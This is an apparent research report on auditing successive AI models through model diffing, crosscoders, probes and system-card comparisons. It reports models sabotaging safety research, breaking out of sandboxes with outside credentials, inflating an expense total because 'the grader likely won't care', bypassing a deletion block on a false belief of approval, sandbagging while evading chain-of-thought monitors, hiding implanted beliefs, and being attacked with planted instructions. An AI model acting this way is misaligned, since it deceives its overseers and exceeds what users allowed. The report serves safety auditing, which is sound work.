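The strong signal also seems to depend on narrow training. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning text with an equal amount of ordinary text, every agent's average score fell to 2 or below, and fine-tuning a base model into a chat model left little or no trace. Training a new generation of models is far more varied than the training in these tests.

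### Comparing predictions

A model outputs not only text but also a score for every possible next token. *Diff Mining*, by Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), compares two models on ordinary web text by subtracting the old model's scores from the new one's. Logit diff amplification exaggerates this same difference. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, Diff Mining picks the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token was picked. If "chocolate" rose sharply after sentences about trains and tax law, the new model has probably learned something about chocolate.

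This worked better than the average activation difference in every setting that Kocher and colleagues tried, including when ordinary text made up two thirds of the fine-tuning data. They also tested it on a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" related to the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The token alone doesn't reveal the belief, so an auditor would still have to question the model about chocolate.

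The choice of text mattered here too. Spanish and multilingual text brought out colour tokens, which related to a belief about answers in Spanish that the English text had not revealed.

Kocher and colleagues tested their method only on fine-tuned pairs. It needs no access to activations and allows different architectures, but the two models must have the same tokenizer. A developer that kept its tokenizer could therefore run it on a successor. However, a new pretraining run would change the scores of many tokens for harmless reasons, such as newer text or better grammar, so a rare unwanted behaviour might not reach the top of the list.

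### What internals could add

Comparing outputs gives direct evidence of behaviour. If the judge finds that a new model gives more harmful advice, the auditor doesn't have to work out whether the difference affects behaviour, as they would with an exclusive latent. But the method can only detect behaviour that occurs in the sampled outputs. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it 37% of the time, and a single occurrence probably wouldn't form a cluster. If it appears on one prompt in 10,000, the same sample will miss it 90% of the time.

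*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that if two explanations of a model predict the same behaviour in every test, the results can't show which is correct. For example, a model might behave well only because it recognises a test, and an auditor who read only its answers could not tell. Internal activations could settle the question if the two explanations involve different computations, although the paper doesn't claim that current tools are good enough.

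This argument is harder to apply to a successor trained from scratch, whose internals would differ from the old model's even if both behaved well. The auditor has to know what a difference means, so the problems of false exclusive latents and unreliable labels apply again.

A crosscoder also learns from a fixed sample of text. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations, while 1,000 answers of at most 1,024 tokens give about a million tokens per model. The larger sample covers more situations, and a model may represent something as it reads a text without mentioning it in an answer. But the crosscoder can't learn a latent for a backdoor's trigger if the trigger is missing from the text. A trigger that occurs once per million tokens would appear about 100 times in the crosscoder's sample, which is probably too few for it to learn a latent for the trigger.

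For fine-tuned pairs, there is some evidence that internal diffs find things that a limited behavioural check misses. This evidence includes the secret words and the higher scores of the agents with internal results. The early warning from OpenAI's toxic persona latent is weaker evidence, because the researchers already knew what behaviour they were looking for.

No published study appears to have shown an internal diff of separately pretrained models finding something that a thorough output comparison missed. Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected the copyright refusal their crosscoder found in GPT-OSS-20B, but they did not run an output pipeline on the same pair of models. Researchers could easily run one on ordinary chat prompts and on a second set that includes requests for song lyrics and book passages. If the pipeline's hypotheses from the ordinary prompts included the refusals,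 the crosscoder would have helped explain the behaviour but would not have been needed to discover it.

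## How developers audit successive frontier models

A developer has the weights of both generations, so it could run an internal diff alongside every comparison of outputs. But as of March 2026 Anthropic had not tried cross-architecture diffing on frontier models. In most audits published since then, developers instead rerun automated tests on the new model, compare the scores with those of earlier models, and use the comparison to decide which of the more resource-intensive tests to skip.

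Developers publish these results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic also writes Risk Reports, which cover all its models together. In both, it applies its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's Opus models are for general use. Its Mythos models are more powerful in some areas and open only to approved organisations. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos with stricter safeguards.

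### Which tests developers repeat

For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reran its automated biology tests on several snapshots and reported the best score on each test (*System Card*, 2026). On virology questions that include images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.47 for Opus 4.8.

Most of the alignment assessment, which looks for unwanted goals and behaviour, was also new. Anthropic ran about 1,000 automated investigations on each model it compared, and it screened 15% of the transcripts from Opus 5's reinforcement learning.

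Auditors can reuse old tests more easily than old scores. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compared an early version of Opus 5 with four older Claude models, it reran all its tests on the release versions of the older models. It had also written new prompts for one test, which asks models to tell an evaluation from real use, and these raised every model's score. Using the older models' earlier scores on that test would therefore have overstated Opus 5's improvement.

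OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly advises readers not to compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. It compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on current tests instead. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

Both companies also test new models with attacks developed against older ones. One OpenAI test set consists of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI says we should expect the earlier models to do worse on these prompts, so Astra's better score is partly a result of how the test was made. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker learned to plant malicious instructions by practising on earlier models. It then succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8. Some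 of that gap may be because the attacks were tuned to older models. Such tests are good evidence that a developer has fixed known weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that the new model has no weaknesses of its own. OpenAI therefore also ran new rounds of automated attacks on Astra.

Some tests become too easy to be useful. Anthropic dropped a cybersecurity benchmark from the Opus 5 card because the best models scored close to the maximum, and OpenAI retired two tests of resistance to malicious instructions for the same reason.

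### Conclusions that rest on a stronger model

Anthropic skipped the biology tests of Opus 5 that need human participants. These include red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's work. Anthropic says it did so because Opus 5 does not exceed the capabilities of Mythos 5, a stronger model it had already assessed.

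The argument matters most for Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. On the automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better, so the scores alone could not show that Opus 5 was the weaker model.

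Anthropic relied on a small experiment instead. It gave Mythos 5 and an early snapshot of Opus 5 each 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. The Opus 5 snapshot tried twice, at different effort settings. In one attempt it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced none. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 gets stuck checking its own work and is less able to replace a specialist.

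Three runs are little evidence for such an important judgement, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale. The time limit and the early snapshot may also have contributed to the failures.

Anthropic made similar arguments about Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.5, comparing each with another of its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier set by the company's most capable model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the biology and chemistry tests and kept several of the weaknesses that had ruled out the highest risk level for Mythos 5.1. The Opus 5.5 comparison resembles a diff because Anthropic examined whether particular findings about one model still held for the next, but it compared what the models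 could do rather than their internals.

None of these comparisons requires a shared lineage. Anthropic compared the biological risk of Opus 5 with that of Mythos 5, not Opus 5's immediate predecessor, Opus 4.8, because Mythos 5 was the strongest model it had assessed. This is a reasonable way to set an upper limit on capability, since a weaker model should be less dangerous however its developer trained it. The argument would fail if the weaker model were better at the one skill that mattered, so the similar biology scores weaken Anthropic's case.

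For automated AI research, Anthropic relied more on new evidence. It once used a set of research tasks to show that models fell short of its threshold, but Opus 5 exceeds the top human level on all but two of them, so they can no longer show this. The main evidence now comes from Anthropic's staff, who used Opus 5 extensively before release and found it far from able to replace them. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

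### Behaviour that changes between generations

A model's alignment is harder to infer from its predecessor than its capabilities are. AISI tested whether Claude models would continue sabotaging AI safety research when given a transcript in which they had already begun. Mythos Preview did so 1.7% of the time, and Mythos 5, the next generation, did so 13.6% of the time. Opus 5 did so in only 2 of 1,482 samples. An auditor who assumed Mythos 5 would behave like its predecessor would have missed a large increase in sabotage.

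A model can get slightly worse in some areas even when it improves overall, and a single average score can hide this. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but easier to mislead with a harmful system prompt. It also found that Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and covert influence campaigns worse.

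The newest comparison covers five models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment in which a model can run code. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists how often each model used credentials or files from outside:

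| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, so the fall from 39% to 3.1% may overstate how much behaviour improved outside tests. AISI had raised the same problem with Opus 5, which distinguished AISI's scenarios from real use 95% of the time when asked to compare the two. AISI wrote that it is unclear whether a model can act on such a suspicion without mentioning it.

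### Internal methods

Methods that examine a model's activations could help detect suspicions that the model doesn't mention, and Anthropic used such methods on Opus 5. A Claude-based investigator received transcripts that other monitoring had flagged, along with a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations. The investigator looked for places where the activations seemed to contradict the model's stated reasoning or to contain information the model hadn't written down.

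In one transcript, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and mention the overlap, but the autoencoder's descriptions at that point included the thought that "the grader likely won't care". The prompt had not mentioned a grader. The final answer gave the inflated total without a note. In another transcript, the model was about to work around a block on deleting data, and the descriptions suggested that it believed the user had approved, although the user had not.

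Anthropic grouped such findings into six themes, including awareness of a grader and awareness that a fact was invented. The company does not report whether these patterns were more common than in Mythos 5 or Opus 4.8, so the analysis doesn't show what changed between generations. Anthropic did compare features for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only between snapshots of that model.

Anthropic used the procedure from its Mythos 5 audit on Opus 5, but doesn't say in its account of the analysis whether it trained a new autoencoder. It probably needed one if Opus 5 was newly pretrained, since a similar tool failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, even though that model descends from the one the tool was made for. The activations came mostly from an early snapshot of Opus 5, so the results may not apply exactly to the released version.

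Anthropic also uses internal methods to safeguard its released models. A probe checks Claude's activations during every conversation for signs of harmful hacking requests and passes suspicious cases to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. The company says that the hacking classifier it built for Fable 5 "also applies" to Opus 5, with one category of request now allowed. Anthropic may have reused the trained probe, or only the rules and training data. A probe's weights fit one model's coordinates, so direct reuse would suggest that Fable 5 and Opus 5 share a lineage, unless Anthropic first translated Opus 5's activations into Fable 5's coordinates.

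The training data would be easy to reuse in either case because it is text. Anthropic could run the same labelled conversations through any new model and train a new probe on the resulting activations. Unlike Kim and colleagues' shared space, this method needs no map between the two models, but it works only for problems that someone has already labelled.

A monitoring method can also become less useful from one generation of models to the next, as OpenAI found with Astra. OpenAI detects misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Astra controlled what it wrote there better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought,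 though the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

### Whether the new model was newly pretrained

An auditor has to know whether a new model started from its predecessor's weights before choosing a diffing method, because several methods work only if it did.

Anthropic calls Opus 5 "an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8" and says that post-training followed "the pretraining process", but doesn't say whether that process began from random weights. The model's knowledge extends to May 2026, which doesn't settle the question because a developer can also add recent knowledge by continuing to train old weights on new text. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a review of Anthropic's public summary of training data, classifies Opus 5 as a new model rather than a fine-tuned one. This is the clearest published indication that Opus 5 was trained from scratch, but it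 comes from outside the company.

For the June release, Anthropic described Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of "a new large language model". *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists the model's architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents that model as the first of a new family, although its system card calls it an upgrade to Opus 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described the release as an upgrade. Those models produce text up to 30% faster than the previous versions, which could come from either a new architecture or running the same design more efficiently.

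The evidence for a new pretraining run is better for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's card attributes part of the improvement in alignment to the composition of the pretraining data, and the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions large investments in pretraining. OpenAI's training summary also states that Astra does not modify or fine-tune a prior model. Together, these statements make a new pretraining run very likely, although the card's section on training does not directly confirm it.

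| Model | How the developer describes it | Which kind of diff would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | New large language model | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Claude Opus 5 | Upgrade to Opus 4.8 | Probably one for separately trained models, if AIAL's classification is right |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Upgrade to Opus 5, first of a new family | Unclear from these descriptions |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Upgrade of Fable and Mythos | Unclear from this description |
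| GPT-6 Astra | New generation | Very probably one for separately trained models |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Based on Gemini 3 Pro | One for fine-tuned pairs |

Google's model cards for the Gemini 3 family are the most explicit about lineage, but they may give auditors of a successor fewer earlier findings to use. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, compares Anthropic's card for that model with Google's and complains that Google listed tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results. He makes the same complaint about several of Anthropic's tests. An outside auditor can't rely on an audit of the predecessor model without knowing what it found.

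### What triggers a new assessment

Anthropic publishes a system card with every model release, but the amount of testing depends mainly on capability. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that it may omit uplift trials and other costly investigations for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. It therefore accepts evidence from another model that is at least as capable. The card's account of this process does not list a new pretraining run as a trigger for fuller testing, so a model pretrained from scratch could get a lighter assessment than a fine-tuned version of Mythos that scored higher.

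Anthropic promised a separate report on sabotage risk for each future frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required protections for Astra even in internal use, because OpenAI had determined that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI then paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new rules. It also introduced alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before wider use as coding agents inside the company.

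Anthropic publishes Risk Reports regularly, not for each new model. Between reports, each system card describes how the new model changes the latest overall assessment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the newest card's alignment risk update under the heading "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta". He also disputes Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research.

An update of this kind is only as reliable as the assessment it starts from. In July, Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned behaviour by Opus 5 to be very low and unchanged, because Opus 5 was no more capable than Fable 5 and seemed no worse aligned. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised the general level from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. This revised the judgement about earlier models on which the Opus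 5 assessment rested, although Opus 5 itself had not changed.

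## How much of an audit a diff could spare

Developers already reuse test prompts and labelled text across audits, but they repeat most measurements on each new model. An audit leaves behind results (such as a refusal rate), the tools that produced them (such as a set of prompts or a probe), and the methods for building those tools. Reusing a result would save an auditor the most work, and reusing only a method would save the least.

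### What carries over from each part of an audit

The table covers a successor that shares no weights with the old model.

| Part of the audit | Does the result carry over? | Does the tool? | Does the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | No, except as a baseline | Usually, unless the new model has outgrown the test | Yes |
| Labels for features | Partly, if the auditor keeps the old dictionary | Partly, with a new encoder and decoder | Yes |
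| Probes for known dangers | No | The labelled text does, but the probe needs a trained map between the models | Yes |
| Analysis of circuits | Only as a hypothesis to test | The test prompts and software do | Yes |
| Search for unknown dangers | No | Partly, such as an automated investigator and its starting prompts | Yes |

Behavioural tests are easy to reuse because they consist of text, but some depend on the weaknesses of a particular model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests of whether a natural language autoencoder can reveal attributes that a model represents but can't reliably report. They suit models about as capable as Qwen3-8B, but not Claude Opus 4.8, which can report the same attributes directly. The paper suggests choosing new attributes that the stronger model can't report, so only the method can be reused.

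Comparing scores also requires access to the old model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes fairness audits of four models, from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, and an attempt to repeat them a year later. The researchers could not re-audit three of the models under the same identifier or through the same access path. They could test the old model and its successor on the same day only for OpenAI, so for the other three pairs they can't separate the effect of the new model from that of the year in between. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping its old weights, but an outside auditor often can't.

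Ognev and colleagues say the usual practice is to train and label a separate autoencoder for every model. The open Gemma Scope collection alone contains millions of latents that need descriptions. With a frozen dictionary, an auditor can reuse the old labels, but not the old findings about each latent's effect.

Probes take little effort to rebuild but are hard to validate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to detect a sleeper agent. They used pairs of prompts that asked a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and answered it "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. Subtracting the average activation on the "no" prompts from the average on the "yes" prompts gave a single direction. An activation's position along this direction separated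 triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99, although the prompt pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

An auditor could build a new probe almost immediately by running the same prompts through a successor. But MacDiarmid and colleagues could check that theirs worked because they knew the trigger. If a probe detects nothing in a new model that has never misbehaved, the danger may be absent or the probe may not work. Barez and colleagues advise against treating a probe's low accuracy as proof that a property is missing, and against judging a model's safety from probes.

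A circuit is a group of components, such as attention heads, that produce a behaviour through their connections. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the components carrying out an algorithm can change during a single training run while the model keeps performing it. A list of a circuit's heads can therefore go out of date even if behaviour stays the same, and there is no reason to expect a separately trained model to use the same heads. The auditor can still look for the algorithm found in the old model, which should take less work than starting with no hypothesis.

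Auditors can reuse the least from the old model's audit when they search for unknown dangers, since finding nothing in the old model is weak evidence about a new one. A diff is most attractive for this search because it gives them somewhere to start.

### How many latents to review

A diff saves work mainly on the internal examination. In the dictionary of 131,072 latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken used, 117,964 are shared and 6,554 are exclusive to each model. The auditor would want to review both exclusive sets, since the old model's set could reveal a safeguard that the new model has lost. How many shared latents to review depends on how much the auditor trusts them.

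The table estimates the work under three policies. It counts 30 steered answers for an exclusive latent, as in Jiralerspong and Bricken's steering test, and 60 for a shared one, since the auditor has to compare its effects in both models. In their comparison of Llama and Qwen, Claude flagged 602 of the 13,108 exclusive latents (4.6%) as potentially harmful. The table applies the same rate to shared latents, which is a guess.

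| Policy for shared latents | Latents to review | Latents that Claude would flag | Steered answers to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust them all | 13,108 | about 600 | 0.4 million |
| Test a random 3,000 | 16,108 | about 740 | 0.6 million |
| Recheck them all | 131,072 | about 6,000 | 7.5 million |

Trusting the shared latents removes 90% of this review, but the review is only one part of an audit. If the review took a fifth of the auditor's time, this would save 18% of the total.

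Sampling can show that changes among the shared latents are uncommon. If the auditor tests $n$ random latents and finds no changed effect, the 95% upper limit on the share that changed is the value of $p$ for which

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05$$

which is roughly $3/n$. For 3,000 latents the limit is 0.1%, so up to about 118 of the shared latents could still behave differently. The sample also has only a 2.5% chance of including any particular latent. It is therefore a reasonable check on the dictionary as a whole but a poor way to find one dangerous exception.

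Rechecking everything would take up to 1.5 billion tokens if each answer had the 200 tokens that Jiralerspong and Bricken allow. Programs could do much of the rechecking, so following up about 6,000 flagged latents might take longer than generating the answers. If everything is rechecked, the diff no longer reduces the number of latents to review and only helps decide which to review first.

Even the policy that requires the least auditing assumes that the old audit covered the shared latents. The old auditor tested latents from an earlier dictionary, while the new crosscoder learned its own. The two sets can be matched by their directions in the old model, but Paulo and Belrose found that retraining a dictionary of about this size for Llama 3 8B reproduced only 30% of its latents. If the same rate applied here, about 35,000 of the shared latents would match one that the old auditor had examined,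 and about 83,000 would not. Freezing the old dictionary would avoid this mismatch, but a second dictionary would then have to capture whatever is new.

### The chance of missing a real difference

Some differences between Llama and Qwen appeared in only two of three runs that differed in their random seed. If a difference has a probability $p$ of appearing in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs all miss it is

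$$(1 - p)^n$$

An auditor usually needs to find more than one difference. If there are ten, three runs at the table's $p = 2/3$ find all of them only 69% of the time.

| Runs | Chance of missing one difference | Chance of finding all ten | Chance of missing one if half the differences are harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 2% | 33% |
| 2 | 11% | 31% | 22% |
| 3 | 4% | 69% | 15% |

The last column shows why the independence assumption matters. If half the differences appear in every run and the other half in only a third of runs, the average is still two in three, but extra runs help much less because they mostly find the differences that always appear. An auditor who doesn't know which kind a difference is can't treat the runs as independent.

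Runs that change only the seed share the same text, layers, token alignment and dictionary size, so if one of these hides a difference, every run will miss it. Changing the layer or the text between runs would probably be more useful. The estimate of two in three is uncertain, since a difference that appears in only a third of runs would still appear in exactly two of three 22% of the time.

Three runs also produce up to 39,324 exclusive latents, about 30% of the size of the dictionary, before the auditor removes duplicates. Keeping only differences that appear in at least two runs would shorten the list, but the auditor would then have a 26% chance of missing a difference that each run has a two-in-three chance of finding.

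### Changes that exclusive latents do not show

Barez and colleagues define model diffing to include differences in how two models use the features and circuits they share. A list of latents exclusive to one model leaves out most of these differences, as well as some other kinds.

A model can use an old feature for a new purpose. Suppose both models represent that the user is a beginner. The old model uses this to simplify its explanations, while the new one also uses it to leave out warnings that a beginner wouldn't notice were missing. A crosscoder rebuilds activations at one layer, and its loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with them, so the beginner latent would still count as shared. Barez and colleagues give an example from attention heads. Induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, can turn into heads that help a model infer a task from a few examples.

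A new model can also combine the same features into new circuits. Both the old and new models might represent that a piece of code has a bug and that the tests don't cover it, but the old model reports every bug, while the new one stays silent when both features are active. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) measured a similar kind of change in models fine-tuned on arithmetic they had done badly. On three tasks, the connections between circuit components changed two to three times as much as the components themselves. This is only an analogy, since the components are not crosscoder latents and the models were not trained from scratch. A new combination of features may also create a new direction at a later layer, where a crosscoder could find it, as may have happened with copyright refusal in GPT-OSS-20B.

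A feature can keep its meaning but become active more often or at a lower threshold. Suppose a feature for users who want reassurance is active on 2% of the old model's tokens and 6% of the new model's, and the new model becomes more flattering as a result. A crosscoder has one strength per latent for both models. In the simplest case, that strength is 1 wherever the new model has the feature. The old model has it on only a third of those tokens, so the best decoder vector for the old model is a third as long. With $q$ as the share of tokens on which each model has the feature, the relative decoder norm for the new model is

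$$R = \frac{1}{1 + q_{old}/q_{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + 1/3} = 0.75$$

Jiralerspong and Bricken used a cutoff of 0.8 in their synthetic test, so this latent would count as shared. A feature would have to become more than four times as common to exceed that cutoff.

An auditor could detect this change by counting how often each model uses a latent, which SharedSAE allows and an ordinary crosscoder does not. Ognev and colleagues summarise the counts as the effective number of models that use a latent. For two models that select it on $n_A$ and $n_B$ tokens, this is

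$$\frac{(n_A + n_B)^2}{n_A^2 + n_B^2}$$

which is 2 for equal use and 1 if only one model uses it. For 200 and 600 tokens it is 1.6.

Finally, a behaviour may depend on inputs that the crosscoder's training sample doesn't contain. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on web pages and chat logs, which probably include few long sessions in which a model edits files and runs commands. If a new model had learned to delete log files after a permission error, the crosscoder might never receive the activations involved. Adding transcripts of such sessions would help, but the auditor would have to think of them first, which weakens the main advantage of diffing over behavioural tests.

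### The case for repeating the whole audit

An auditor who trusts a shared latent relies on an old finding that its effect on the earlier model's output was harmless. The crosscoder provides evidence that both models represent something similar at one layer. To learn whether the effect is also the same, the auditor has to steer the new model or test its behaviour, which is the work that trusting the latent was meant to avoid.

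Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation validated at one checkpoint may not hold at another checkpoint of the same model, because features drift and components change roles. Two models that started from different random weights have even less in common. Ognev and colleagues found only partial agreement in effects between separately trained models.

One reply is that the auditor could recheck only the shared latents that matter, because checking a known effect takes less work than discovering it. At the flagging rate assumed above, the auditor would check about 5,400 shared latents and 600 exclusive ones. Adding a random sample of 3,000 others would bring the total to about 9,000, or 7% of the dictionary. This seems a sensible compromise for features with clear labels, such as explosives or hacking, but it fails for behaviour that no single label describes, such as sycophancy in Jiralerspong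 and Bricken's comparison.

### The case for screening

Repeating the full audit would not examine everything either. Kocher and colleagues point to auditing games in which teams search for problems that researchers have planted. Some teams failed to uncover a model's hidden beliefs about reward models after tens of researcher-hours. In another game, auditors correctly classified only one of five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on some tasks. Auditors of a real successor don't even know whether there is anything to find, so they need a way to decide where to spend their time.

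Suppose an auditor has time to examine 1,000 latents, and 50 of the new model's 124,518 latents reflect a dangerous change. Suppose also that the diff correctly classifies half of these 50 as exclusive and wrongly classifies the rest as shared. The auditor would find 0.4 dangerous latents on average by choosing at random from all the latents, and 3.8 by choosing at random from the 6,554 exclusive ones. The diff makes the search about nine times as productive, even though it misclassifies half of the dangerous latents. Choosing latents by their labels would also beat choosing at random, so the diff's real advantage is probably smaller.

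Inspecting only the new model shows what it relies on now, but a diff can also show what changed in the update. *Delta-Audit* (2025) does this for ordinary classifiers by scoring how much each input feature mattered to each model and subtracting the old model's scores from the new model's. For a safety audit, whether a behaviour is dangerous matters more than whether it is new, but knowing that it is new could help a developer trace it to a change in training.

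An auditor who uses the diff only for screening, as Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend, might still neglect the shared latents, where the other 25 dangerous changes in the example would remain. They can limit this risk by setting aside some time for latents that the diff did not select.

Researchers could use an auditing game to measure how much time a diff saves. They would plant the same behaviour in a separately trained successor, give the diff to half of the teams, and compare the two halves' times and success rates.
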